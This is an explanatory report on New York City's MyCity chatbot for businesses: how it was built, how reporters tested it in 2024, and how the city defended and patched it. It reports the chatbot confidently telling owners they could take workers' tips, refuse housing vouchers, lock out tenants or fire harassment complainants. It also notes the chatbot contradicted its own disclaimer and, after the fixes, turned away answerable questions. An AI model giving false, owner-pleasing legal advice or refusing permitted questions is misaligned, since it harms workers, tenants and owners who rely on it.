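# New York City's MyCity chatbot and its unlawful advice to businesses

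## How New York City came to run a chatbot for businesses, 2022 to early 2024

In the fall of 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot on its official website to answer questions, mainly from people who owned or wanted to start a business. In March 2024, reporters found that some of its answers advised businesses to break the law, but Mayor Eric Adams kept it online. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "unusable" and said that ending it would help close a budget gap, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city switched it off in February 2026.

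### MyCity and the agencies behind it

The chatbot was part of MyCity, planned as an online portal for all city services and benefits. In January 2022, his first month as mayor, Adams signed an order that merged the city's technology operations into one agency, the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), and announced that OTI would build the portal. The City Comptroller, New York's elected financial officer, later reviewed the plan in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). Low-income New Yorkers were missing out on benefits because each program had its own application, asked for much the same documents and sometimes required an interview during the workweek. MyCity was meant to let them apply for several programs at once. OTI intended to build it with its own staff, but found it had too few and used about 50 outside vendors.

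The first piece opened in March 2023 and moved the application for child care assistance, until then a paper process, onto the web.

Business owners came next, and they had a similar complaint. In the press release for the launch, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), Andrew Rigie, who headed the trade group NYC Hospitality Alliance, listed five agencies that a restaurant has to deal with (health, buildings, fire, environmental protection, and consumer and worker protection), each with its own permits and its own website or help desk. Adams had already signed a 2022 bill by Council Member Julie Menin that called for a single portal for small businesses. OTI redesigned the city's existing website, NYC Business, and renamed it MyCity Business. According to New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law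 94 of 2022*, OTI managed the technology contracts for the new site, while the Department of Small Business Services (SBS), which helps owners with permits, rules and loans, supported the content.

The idea of adding a chatbot had more to do with calls to 311, the city's information and complaints service. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer and head of OTI, told the City Council in September 2024 that over 70 percent of those calls were from people who only wanted information and needed nothing done by an agency. Fraser hoped that software could answer many of their questions, and he described the business chatbot as a first, limited test of the idea, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality* (2024).

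Advising businesses was an odd place to start if the aim was to relieve 311 of simple questions, such as whether the city has suspended its parking rules today. What an employer or shopkeeper may do is often a question of law, and an owner who acts on a wrong answer can be fined.

### The launch

Adams presented the chatbot on October 16, 2023, together with the city's Artificial Intelligence Action Plan. The plan contained 37 actions. The Mayor's Office wrote that 29 of them would start or finish within a year; Fraser said at the event that the city would complete 27, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023). The plan's actions included standards for buying AI, a network of outside advisers, and a framework to help agencies weigh the risks of an AI tool and decide whether it suited the job. Adams presented the chatbot as an example of the tools he had in mind, and the city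 released it to the public the same morning it promised the framework.

The city has given two dates for the opening. The press release and the later compliance report both date the business site's launch to October 16. The Comptroller's auditors put the chatbot's launch in September 2023, as did OTI in its own yearly filings. Fraser also told the Council that the business portal had opened "last September", in testimony published as citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). The most likely explanation is that the site opened quietly some weeks before the announcement, though the city has not said so in any of these documents. This would fit a remark at the launch by Shawnaé Dixon, a restaurant owner from Staten Island, who told the audience that she already used the site every day and typed her questions into it.

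Fraser told the Council that OTI had done a "substantial" amount of in-house testing before releasing the chatbot, and had also let members of the public try it to learn how they felt about its look and feel, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024). Such public trials measure whether people like a chatbot, but they are a poor check on whether its answers are right, since an owner who already knew the rule would have had little reason to ask. When the Comptroller's auditors brought up testing, OTI gave them a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which had too little detail for them to judge whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

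### How a chatbot of this kind answers

The chatbot used a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes an answer by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such a model often learns enough from its training text to produce true sentences, but it produces false ones the same way, without looking facts up, and they read just as smoothly. Engineers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

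A general model on its own is a bad source for a city's rules, because its training text may contain little about them or an old version. The usual remedy is grounding: giving the model chosen documents and instructing it to answer from them.

In a typical grounded system, developers first collect pages they trust, cut them into passages and build a searchable index. When a café owner asks about putting tables on the sidewalk, the software searches the index for the few passages that best match the question. It combines the developers' instructions, those passages and the question into a longer text that the owner never sees. The model takes this text as its input and writes the reply a word or part of a word at a time. Links to the source pages often appear below the reply.

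Errors can occur at each of these points. The right page may be missing from the collection. A landlord is running a business, for instance, but the rules on choosing tenants may be on the website of an agency whose pages nobody included. A well-designed system would then give no answer instead of passing along the closest match, as a poorly designed one would. Even if the page is in the collection, the search may miss it because the owner and the page use different words for the same thing. The search may also return a passage with the general rule but omit the exception two paragraphs further down.

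Even when its input includes the right passage, a model can write something the passage does not support, drawing on its training or on an assumption in the question. Most chatbots also choose among likely next words partly at random, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers. OTI officials later acknowledged to the auditors that generative AI output may not always be consistent.

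At the launch, Adams warned that a chatbot that searched the entire internet could return misinformation. He said the city had avoided this by restricting the sources, so its chatbot would give people "the accurate and correct information". Restricting the sources helps by keeping out bad web pages, but it only controls what goes into the model. The model still predicts its reply, and its general training was over before the city selected any pages for it.

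### What the city confirmed about the design

Most of the ingredients are on record. A 2021 law, Local Law 35, requires the city to report each year on the algorithmic tools that its agencies use, and the entry closest to the launch is in New York City's *LL35* (2024). There OTI named Microsoft's Azure AI service, an OpenAI model that it called "ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo", and a contractor, Nuvalence, which handled the implementation. Fraser later confirmed to the Council that the first version ran on GPT-3.5, in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). At the launch he had said that an internal team led the work with outside partners. (Reporters also asked him what it had cost, and he promised to follow up.)

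The chatbot's source material was more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages. GovTech, a trade publication, reported in *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023) that all of it came from SBS. That may be slightly too narrow, because OTI's entry also mentions a second area called "MyCity Basics".

OTI did not describe a search step in that entry, but it is fairly safe to infer that the chatbot had one. GPT-3.5 Turbo could take in a few dozen pages of text at most, so something had to choose among the 2,000 pages for each question. OTI also wrote that the replies came with references, which are easy to provide when software has just fetched the passages and hard to provide when a model generates an answer from its training alone.

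The main alternative is that the city trained the model itself on SBS pages. The chatbot's page described it as "trained" to provide official information, which suggests this, as does Fraser's remark to the Council about content "we wanted it to learn". But people often use those words loosely, and OTI's entry describes the training data as the vendor's property.

The two later reports, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), which covers 2024, and its 2026 report of the same title, which covers 2025, also list the chatbot near the end. By then the chatbot ran on a newer OpenAI model, and the consulting firm EY had replaced Nuvalence on the vendor list. In the entry for 2025, OTI refers to the chatbot's "index" and classifies its computation as "ranking", which it defines as picking an ordered list out of a collection. Both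 terms suggest a search, but "index" is better evidence than "ranking", which is weak evidence because OTI had filed the same chatbot under "data generation" a year earlier.

### The promise and the warning

Owners heard two different things about how far to rely on the chatbot's answers. In the press release, the Mayor's Office promised "actionable and trusted information" on topics including how to comply with codes and regulations and avoid violations and fines. Kevin Kim, the SBS commissioner, demonstrated the chatbot at the launch by asking it how to start a restaurant. He called it owners' "new executive assistant" and told them they would never again have to go from page to page looking for information.

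The chatbot's opening screen, which GovTech reproduced, was more guarded. Its three columns covered sample questions, what the chatbot could do, and its limitations. The second column said the chatbot provided "official NYC business information", only in English for now. The third warned that it "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city also advised users to verify the answers. It said it would keep conversations for 30 days, separately from the user's MyCity account, and might review them to improve the tool.

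It is hard to follow both messages at once, because an owner who checks every answer against the city's web pages is back to going from page to page, the chore Kim had just declared over. The warning was also generic. "Occasionally" didn't indicate how often the answers were wrong, and the sentence didn't single out legal questions as needing particular care. The press release did describe the site and the chatbot as still in beta, meaning that they were open to the public while still being tested. But a small-business owner who reads "official" on a city website has some reason to take the answer as the city's own.

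Fraser told the Council that by the end of September 2024, about 141,000 people had visited the business site and more than 19,000 of them had asked the chatbot questions.

### The panel of March 2024

About five months after the launch, Kim and Rakesh Malhotra, co-founder of Nuvalence, discussed the chatbot on a panel moderated by Ben Max of New York Law School. The local newsroom THE CITY obtained a recording, and The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* quotes from it at some length.

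Kim called the chatbot a "baby step" into AI. He said that trust was the most important thing when a government used such tools, and that this one had already earned it while serving people around the clock without putting them on hold. He brought up Air Canada, which was sued after its chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer about bereavement refunds. "That can't happen to government," Kim said, adding that the city must not lose people's trust "even one time".

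That is a very high standard for a program built on a language model, and Malhotra did not hold the chatbot to it. He told the same audience that AI was moving fast, that being at the forefront carried some risk, and that people should be judicious about a rollout and "expect some bumps". He also praised how Kim's office had worked with his company. He said that every conversation had been about how to get to yes, and that the team had worked through its concerns without letting them slow things down.

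Kim and Malhotra both vouched for the chatbot, but their expectations of it conflicted. If some wrong answers were inevitable, as the contractor implied, the commissioner's condition would eventually fail. Much would then depend on whether business owners had read the warnings on the opening screen and verified the answers, as the city advised. The Markup published its first investigation of the chatbot's answers on March 29, 2024.

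## The wrong answers found in March and April 2024

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, published the investigation *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* with THE CITY and with Documented, which covers the city's immigrant communities. Its reporters asked the chatbot questions that a landlord, an employer or a restaurant owner might ask, and compared the answers with the law. They found false answers on housing, workers' rights and consumer protection, and similar errors in other languages, although the city had launched the chatbot as English-only.

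The Markup repeatedly asked the chatbot whether landlords have to accept Section 8 vouchers, a federal subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent to a private landlord. Landlords in New York City generally do, and at one point the chatbot gave a reporter that answer. But when ten members of The Markup's staff separately asked the same question, the chatbot told all ten that landlords do not have to accept the vouchers.

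Ten is a small number, but the result is fairly informative. If the chatbot had been equally likely to answer yes or no, ten noes in a row would come up about once in a thousand tries. Even with a 74 percent chance of a no each time, they would come up only about one time in twenty. So the wrong answer was very probably the usual one, and the reporter's correct answer the exception. (This assumes that the ten attempts were independent and that nobody altered the chatbot between them.)

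### Seven answers and the law

Rosalind Black, citywide housing director at the legal aid organization Legal Services NYC, tried the chatbot after hearing about The Markup's results. She got the answers on lockouts and rent in this table. The other five came from The Markup's questions.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Law |
|---|---|---|
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though an employer may count some tips toward the minimum wage |
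| Must a landlord accept Section 8 vouchers? | No | Yes, except for some rentals where the owner or the owner's family lives |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, unless it has a machine that converts cash to a prepaid card |
| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not if the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Does the law limit the rent a landlord may charge? | No | Yes, for rent-stabilized apartments |
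| Must an employer give notice of schedule changes? | No rules exist | Yes, in fast food and in shops with 20 or more workers |
| May a funeral business conceal its prices? | Yes | No, the Federal Trade Commission forbids it |

The voucher answer was probably the most damaging of the seven. Source-of-income discrimination means refusing a tenant because a voucher or other lawful assistance would pay the rent. The city outlawed it in 2008, and it is consistently the most common complaint to the city's Commission on Human Rights, according to Brand (2026) in *New York’s highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters*. About 123,000 households in the city pay part of their rent with Section 8.

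The NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Best Practices for Housing Providers to Avoid Source of Income Discrimination* (2023) gives only two exceptions. An owner may refuse a voucher for a unit in a building that houses no more than two families, if the owner or the owner's family lives there and nobody has advertised the unit publicly. An owner may also refuse a voucher for a room in a home where the owner or a relative lives. Neither exception applies if the unit itself receives public assistance. Any other landlord who followed the chatbot's answer would have risked uncapped damages and a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for a willful violation.

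The city's ban on voucher discrimination looked less secure for part of 2026. New York State has a similar law, and in 2022 the state attorney general, Letitia James, sued an Ithaca landlord who had refused Section 8 tenants. The landlord argued that the program's inspections were warrantless searches. On March 5, 2026, a state appeals court upheld a ruling that the state law was unconstitutional (Phillips Nizer, *New York Appellate Court Invalidates Section 8 Source-of-Income Requirement*, 2026). Landlords in New York City then began to challenge the city's rules too, according to City Limits' *Landlords Aim To Further Dent Protections for Housing Voucher Holders* (2026).

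On November 23, 2026, the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed the decision. Chief Judge Rowan Wilson called the landlords' theory "extraordinary and unprecedented". PRRAC (2026), a civil rights policy group, welcomed the reversal as a major victory. The chatbot's answer was wrong in March 2024 and would still be wrong today. Even between the two 2026 rulings, it would have been unsafe advice, because the case concerned state law and the city's own ban was still in effect.

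Under section 196-d of the state's Labor Law, no employer may "demand or accept, directly or indirectly, any part of the gratuities" that an employee receives. The section exempts coat checks, allows waiters to share tips with busboys, and does not affect the practice of adding a fixed percentage for the staff to a banquet bill. FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Labor Law* reproduces the section as it stood in January 2026.

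The more important qualification is the tip credit, which lets an employer pay a tipped worker less than the minimum wage in cash and count tips toward the rest. The city's minimum is now $17 an hour, and a restaurant may pay a tipped food service worker $11.35 of that in cash and count $5.65 in tips, according to NYC Business' *Minimum Wage*. The worker still keeps the tips, but the credit is easy to confuse with taking them because it saves the employer money.

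The chatbot answered that "there are no regulations in New York City" requiring businesses to accept cash. For more than three years, Local Law 34 of 2020, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code*, had forbidden food stores and retail establishments to refuse it. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Prohibition of Cashless Establishments* exempts businesses that have a machine to convert cash to a prepaid card, as well as sales by phone, mail or internet unless the transaction takes place in the store.

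A statewide law much like the city's rule on cash took effect on March 21, 2026, as Gleason and DeWitz explain in *Cash is Back* (2026). It carries fines of up to $1,000 for a first offense and $1,500 for later ones, according to ABC7 New York's *New York State law requiring stores to accept cash payments takes effect*.

Only some employers must give notice of a schedule change. Under the city's Fair Workweek Law, fast food employers must give workers their schedules 14 days ahead and pay a premium for changes, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Stores that mainly sell consumer goods and have 20 or more workers in the city must give 72 hours' notice, with exceptions for events such as a utility failure or a threat to workers' safety. The city had strengthened these rights by October 2025, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York City Expands Scheduling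 and Workplace Protections*.

This law doesn't cover a small bookshop, whose owner would have lost little by believing the chatbot, but a burger franchise that followed its answer could have broken the law every week. Similarly, the rent limits that The Markup pointed to apply to the city's many rent-stabilized apartments but not to every home. The chatbot told Black that "there are no restrictions on the amount of rent" a landlord can charge. A competent adviser would first ask how many people the shop employs, or whether the apartment is stabilized.

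### Tests by readers and other reporters

Black told The Markup that these were basic pillars of housing policy and that the city should take the chatbot down if it could not run it responsibly and accurately.

After the article came out, readers tried their own questions. A tenant attorney named Tyrrell asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs. The chatbot answered no, and Tyrrell posted a screenshot. The Markup then entered the same question twice, word for word, and both replies differed drastically from the one Tyrrell had received. One included a statement that the chatbot was "an AI language model" and "not a lawyer", wording the reporters had never seen in its answers. They suspected that the city was already changing the system.

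Quartz, a business news site, also got mixed results. When it asked about tips, the chatbot gave much the same wrong answer that The Markup had received. But when it asked whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, the chatbot correctly said that they do. The correct answer could be due to random variation or an early repair, and it's impossible to tell which from a single attempt.

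The Associated Press tested the chatbot on April 3. Its answers suggested that an employer may fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, not disclosing a pregnancy or refusing to cut their dreadlocks, according to Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*. All three suggestions were false. In two other answers, the chatbot said that businesses could put their trash out in black garbage bags and did not have to compost, which contradicted waste policies the city was promoting heavily at the time.

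The AP also asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled. "Yes, you can still serve the cheese to customers if it has rat bites," the chatbot answered, and it advised assessing the damage and informing the customers. The answer on harassment was more dangerous, because an angry employer is more likely to ask that question and act on the reply.

A day later, Reuters found the chatbot still giving the wrong answer on cash. The chatbot also gave the city's minimum wage as $15 an hour, although it had risen to $16 at the start of 2024 (Allen, 2024, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*).

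Andrew Rigie of the NYC Hospitality Alliance, whom the Mayor's Office had quoted in its press release for the launch, told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies in the chatbot's answers and that he had seen errors himself. He commended the city for trying to help, but called wrong legal information "a massive liability" and wanted the chatbot fixed as soon as possible. He told Reuters that if he had to ask his lawyers whether an answer was correct, "it defeats the purpose".

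### How common the errors were, and whom they harmed

These tests leave little doubt that the chatbot repeatedly gave false answers to ordinary questions about the law. Different people got the same wrong answers about tips and about cash, and the errors covered subjects as varied as evictions and compost.

The tests do not give an overall error rate. The Markup did not report how many questions its reporters asked or how many answers were right. Reporters and lawyers also chose questions on which a wrong answer would matter, and the question about rat-bitten cheese was plainly an attempt to provoke the chatbot. Business owners may mostly have asked simpler questions, such as where to apply for a permit, and the chatbot may have answered those well. OTI told The Markup that the chatbot had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". The city published no figures with that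 statement, so there is less evidence for the high accuracy rate it implies than for the ten "no" answers about vouchers.

Every wrong answer on the law that these outlets published favored the business over the worker, tenant or customer, including the outdated minimum wage and the reply to Tyrrell. The chatbot may have tended to tell owners what they wanted to hear. But the same selection also affects this pattern, because the reporters were looking for advice to break the law, and an answer that invented a duty for businesses would have made a weaker story. A fair test would need questions on which an error could favor either side.

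Nobody is known to have acted on a wrong answer, though The Markup wrote that it was hard to know whether anyone had. Rigie's business owner had recognized the errors, which suggests that the owner already knew the rules or checked them. The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none, because an owner who believed a wrong answer would have had no reason to report it through the chatbot's feedback form, and a worker who lost tips as a result would not have known that a chatbot was involved.

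### Possible causes

The passages that the software retrieved for each question would be the best evidence of why it gave wrong answers. The outside testers could see only the answers, which suggest more than one fault.

Gaps in the source material probably caused many of the housing errors. The chatbot's pages came mostly or entirely from SBS, while the Commission on Human Rights had put its guidance for landlords on a different part of the city's website. In several wrong answers, the chatbot also denied that any rule existed on cash, rent or schedules. A model might easily write that when its input contains nothing on the subject. The Markup also noticed that the chatbot often gave no links, although OTI described its replies in a filing as coming with references. In those cases, the search may have found no useful page. Gaps in the material do not explain, however, why the chatbot gave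 an answer at all.

Missing pages probably do not explain the wrong answer on tips. When The Markup asked about tips, the chatbot cited the city's information on payroll and tip reporting, so the search had found something relevant. Judging by its title, that page covered how to report tips, not who may keep them. If so, the search had returned the right topic but the wrong rule. Or the page may have contained the right rule and the model contradicted it.

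The harassment answer is even odder, because the ban on firing someone for complaining about harassment is widely known and must have appeared many times in the model's training text. The chatbot may have relied on a passage about employers' general freedom to dismiss staff that was cut off before the exceptions, but this is a guess.

Some of the information was out of date. A minimum wage of $15 was correct when the chatbot launched in the fall of 2023, but the minimum went up in January 2024. Perhaps nobody had updated the SBS page, or the chatbot's index held an old version of it. The model may also have taken the figure from training text written before the increase. Outdated information does not explain the wrong answer about cash, because that law dates from 2020.

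The wording of the questions seems to have mattered less. The Markup asked whether buildings must accept Section 8 vouchers and also asked about tenants "on rental assistance", and the chatbot answered no both times. It made similar errors in other languages. Quartz asked about rental assistance in nearly the same words and got a yes. But none of the testers published a systematic comparison of wordings, so phrasing may still have mattered on some topics.

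Random variation in the model's choice of words could explain why one reporter got a yes on vouchers. It could also explain the different replies to Tyrrell's question, if the city was not changing the system at the time. It does not explain why all ten staff members who asked about vouchers got a no. Something in the system made the wrong answer to that question more likely than the right one, which came up only occasionally, by chance.

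The chatbot used GPT-3.5, a relatively old model, and a newer one might have followed its source pages more faithfully. But nobody published a test of two models on the same questions and pages, which would be needed to tell how much the model contributed to the errors compared with the search and the source material. The model's age probably isn't the whole explanation, since auditors still judged the chatbot unreliable in 2025, after the city had moved to a newer model.

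A safer design was available. Ted Ross, the chief information officer of Los Angeles, told the AP that his city closely curated the content for its chatbots and did not use large language models for them. Such a chatbot typically matches a question to an answer staff have written in advance, so it will not make up a rule about tips, though it can pick the wrong answer and fails on questions nobody anticipated.

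By April 2, the city had put a notice on the page telling users not to treat the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Evidently the developers had added the warning to the web page but not, at least not effectively, to the model's instructions.

The city did not say that spring what was causing the errors. Microsoft told the AP that it was working with city employees to make sure the chatbot's outputs were accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation". That was the aim of the original design and did not explain what had gone wrong. Reuters asked both Microsoft and City Hall what was causing the errors and how they might fix them, and neither answered. OTI said only that it expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following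 week. It may have known the cause by then, but it does not appear to have published an explanation since.

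## Why the city kept the chatbot online and how it tried to repair it

On April 2, 2024, four days after The Markup published its investigation, a reporter at City Hall asked Adams why the chatbot was still online if it was "so wrong". Adams objected to the phrase and said, "It's wrong in some areas, and we've got to fix it," according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript.

Adams argued that developers can test a product in the laboratory only up to a point, then must release it to find the remaining faults. He compared the chatbot to the self-driving car tests that the city had just announced. He said that only fearful people run away from a technology because it isn't working the way they want. He accepted that a trial might reveal enough problems to justify taking a tool down altogether, but he did not say how many wrong answers that would take.

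Mayor Eric Adams had ended a disappointing trial before. In 2023 the city put a 400-pound robot in the Times Square subway station to help the police deter crime and retired it about five months later, Reuters noted in its story on the chatbot.

Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an early website for driving directions. MapQuest used to send people right when they should have gone left, she said, and now it was "almost perfected". But a driver usually notices a wrong turn within minutes, while an employer who keeps part of workers' tips may not learn of the mistake until a worker complains, and the worker loses money in the meantime. Adams's comparison to self-driving cars has a similar weakness, because a car on trial usually has a person at the wheel who can take over.

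Lewis-Martin also complained that the reporters "just wrote a story" instead of bringing their findings to the city first. But The Markup's first article included OTI's statement about thousands of accurate answers, so the agency had heard from the reporters before publication.

Maria Torres-Springer, the deputy mayor responsible for economic development, defended the chatbot more carefully. She said the city had for too long dealt with small businesses mainly by fining them and had left the rules unclear. The chatbot was a pilot, updates were already planned, and the page told users not to rely on it for legal advice. Fabien Levy, the deputy mayor for communications, said that many of the questions in the story had nothing to do with small business. A reporter asked whether that was true of the question about notice for schedule changes. Adams sided with the reporter, saying, "Yes, that's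 a small business question, in my opinion."

The argument for real use has some merit. People phrase questions in ways that testers don't anticipate, and outsiders found errors that OTI's own testing had missed or left in place. But questions about tips, cash and housing vouchers were predictable without a public trial, and a few city lawyers could have checked those answers before the launch.

### The case for taking it down

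Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible". She told Offenhartz of the Associated Press that the city was releasing unproven software without oversight. Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC had already called on the city to fix the chatbot or take it down.

Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told the AP that people trust government more than they trust companies, so officials should consider what happens to someone who follows the advice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote that if a city replaces a person with a chatbot, it loses accountability "while not getting anything in return".

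Microsoft declined to comment for The Markup's first article, and its later statement to the AP didn't include an error rate or a date for a repair.

The critics had the better argument on questions of law. Taking the chatbot down for a few weeks would have inconvenienced owners little, since they could still have used the NYC Business pages and called 311. The city could also have kept it up and blocked questions about employment and housing until someone had checked the answers. Adams spoke as though the city could only fix the chatbot in public or give up on it.

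### The new disclaimer

The city rewrote the warning on the chatbot's page within days of the investigation. The Markup compared the two versions and found that the new one called the chatbot "a beta product" that might give "inaccurate or incomplete" responses, while the old one had warned of "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new warning told users to double-check all responses, using the links in them or the MyCity Business site. It also told them not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice and not to enter sensitive information.

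The new wording was clearer about legal questions, where the known errors were worst, but it was milder in that it replaced "harmful" and "biased" with "incomplete."

The advice to double-check was harder to follow than it sounds. Many replies had no links, and the business site was the chatbot's main source, so a landlord who went there to check an answer about vouchers may have found nothing on them. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, its answer contradicted the notice.

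That September, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made a more basic objection in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*. The city had promised efficiency, but Brennan (2024) argued that having people fact-check the answers the chatbot was supposed to provide helped Microsoft.

### Can an owner rely on the city's answer?

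An owner who followed a wrong answer might want compensation from the city or want to use the answer as a defense against a fine. The Air Canada case that Kim mentioned on the March panel was about compensation.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt spent 1,630.36 Canadian dollars on two flights and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

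In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy through its chatbot. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

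Moffatt v. Air Canada is a weak precedent, although Rivers's view of double-checking sounds bad for a city that told owners to do it. Business Law Today, an American legal publication, pointed out that the decision didn't come from a court. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal scholars, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

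The Air Canada case also differs from the New York case in important ways. Rivers derived the duty of care from the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer, but the city was not selling anything to its chatbot's users. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so Rivers did not have to decide whether clear terms would have protected it.

New York law makes it harder to win damages from a city. In *McLean v. City of New York* (2009), the state's highest court held that a government cannot be held liable for discretionary acts. It can be liable for a routine act, but only if it owed the injured person a special duty beyond its duty to the public. A business owner who had typed a question into a public website would struggle to show such a duty.

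A business owner would also have difficulty using the chatbot's answer as a defense. New York courts rarely apply estoppel, the rule that stops someone from going back on a statement another person has relied on, against government. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the city had issued a permit for a 31-story apartment building in Manhattan and then discovered that zoning rules allowed only 19 stories there. The developer had already built above that height. The court let the city revoke the permit for the upper floors, partly because a diligent developer would have discovered the limit, and the developer eventually had to remove 12 stories. An owner who relied on a chatbot's reply is unlikely to do better than a developer who relied on a signed building permit.

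Criminal law offers a little more protection. Under section 15.20 of New York's Penal Law, people have a defense if they can show they believed their conduct was legal because of an official interpretation from an agency responsible for the law in question. A landlord who locked out a tenant, which is a misdemeanor in the city, might try to use this defense. But neither SBS nor OTI enforces housing law. The landlord would also have to persuade a judge that a language model's reply was an official interpretation, even though the page carried a warning not to treat it as legal advice.

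A waiter could still claim stolen tips regardless of what the city had told the employer. But an owner who honestly relied on the chatbot might face a smaller penalty. For example, the $250,000 maximum for voucher discrimination applies to willful violations, and a landlord who believed the city's own chatbot could argue that the violation was not willful. The chatbot's disclaimer weakens that argument. The Markup reported in January 2026 that the city had at some point begun requiring visitors to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it, which weakens the argument further. The new warning therefore probably protected the city more than it protected the owners who read it.

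These are inferences from cases about other official errors. No court is known to have ruled on whether a wrong answer from the chatbot would excuse a business.

### The repairs of 2024

OTI began with the quickest repair. In April 2024 it carried out several rounds of "prompt tuning" and changed the chatbot's settings, according to New York City's compliance report for that year. Prompt tuning means rewriting the instructions that the software adds to each question. Developers might instruct the model more firmly to use only the passages it has received and to indicate when they contain no answer. This doesn't require retraining the model, which is consistent with OTI's promise in early April of a large improvement as soon as the next week.

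OTI then switched the chatbot from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo in May and to GPT-4o in June, weeks after OpenAI released it. These models were generally better at following instructions and could take in many more passages at once, so they probably reduced the errors. But a better model cannot apply a rule that is missing from its input unless it learned the rule in training.

Gaps in the source material probably caused many of the housing errors, but the city's list of chatbot changes for 2024 includes no new source pages. OTI may have added some as routine work. Fraser told the Council that a team was continuously refining the content.

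In August OTI introduced what it called "advanced question classification" and added better figures to the staff's dashboard. Sorting questions by type helps a team see which subjects a chatbot handles badly, and it can help the software recognize questions it should decline. According to the citymeetings.nyc transcript, Fraser said in September that OTI had tightened the safeguards after the model upgrade. He said the chatbot now told people when a question was outside its use case and referred them to the disclaimer.

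Refusing questions was a sensible repair for a chatbot whose sources covered only part of the law, since a landlord is better off with no answer on vouchers than with a false one. But software that refuses too readily also turns away questions it could have answered, as auditors found in 2025. The Markup later wrote that the city had improved some answers but also appeared to have limited the kinds of questions the chatbot would take. Some of the apparent gain in accuracy may therefore have come from answering fewer questions.

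The city credited both new models with "improved response quality" but published no test results. It could easily have asked the old and new versions the press's questions several times each and released the answers.

### The Council hearing of September 30, 2024

The City Council's Committee on Technology held an oversight hearing on MyCity on September 30, 2024. The New York City Council (2024) called it the first public examination of the portal. By then the city had committed more than $60 million to 97 registered MyCity contracts with 32 vendors, but OTI's representatives could not give a detailed breakdown.

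More than 19,000 people had used the chatbot, or roughly 50 a day since the launch. That number is small compared with the number of businesses in the city, but if only one in a hundred users had received a wrong answer on the law, about 190 people would have been misinformed.

Fraser played down the errors. He said that OTI had reviewed every time someone had asked the chatbot one of the questions in the press reports, and that "outside of the cases that were reported", there were very few. He gave no number, and he may have meant either that few other people had received wrong answers or that few had asked those questions at all. The second reading fits better with The Markup's test, in which all ten staff members got the same wrong answer about vouchers. If the chatbot was that consistent, other people who asked about vouchers around that time would probably have got the wrong answer too.

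The review covered only questions that reporters had already thought of, so it could not reveal errors on other subjects. The city had also said that it kept conversations for 30 days, so unless OTI made an exception, its staff could have reviewed only about a month of use at a time.

Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the committee, told Fraser that the problem was more than a little bump in the road. She said that as recently as the week before, people had asked for basic information, such as how to get started or where to find a permit, and had received answers that were "not necessarily accurate". She did not read out the answers, so it is hard to judge how serious the errors were. But they came months after the move to GPT-4o and concerned simple questions, which a business chatbot should handle best.

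Fraser did not dispute her account. He replied that OTI had upgraded from GPT-3.5 to "4.0", by which he probably meant GPT-4o. When Gutiérrez asked when the upgrade happened, neither he nor the associate commissioner beside him could give an exact date, but they said it was "this summer".

In another citymeetings.nyc transcript, Fraser responded to a question about the public's reaction by mentioning positive feedback, including testimonials from business owners on launch day. Those owners could not have known how the chatbot would perform over the following year. SBS also received only 16 questions or complaints about the whole business site in 2024, but that is weak evidence that the chatbot's answers were right.

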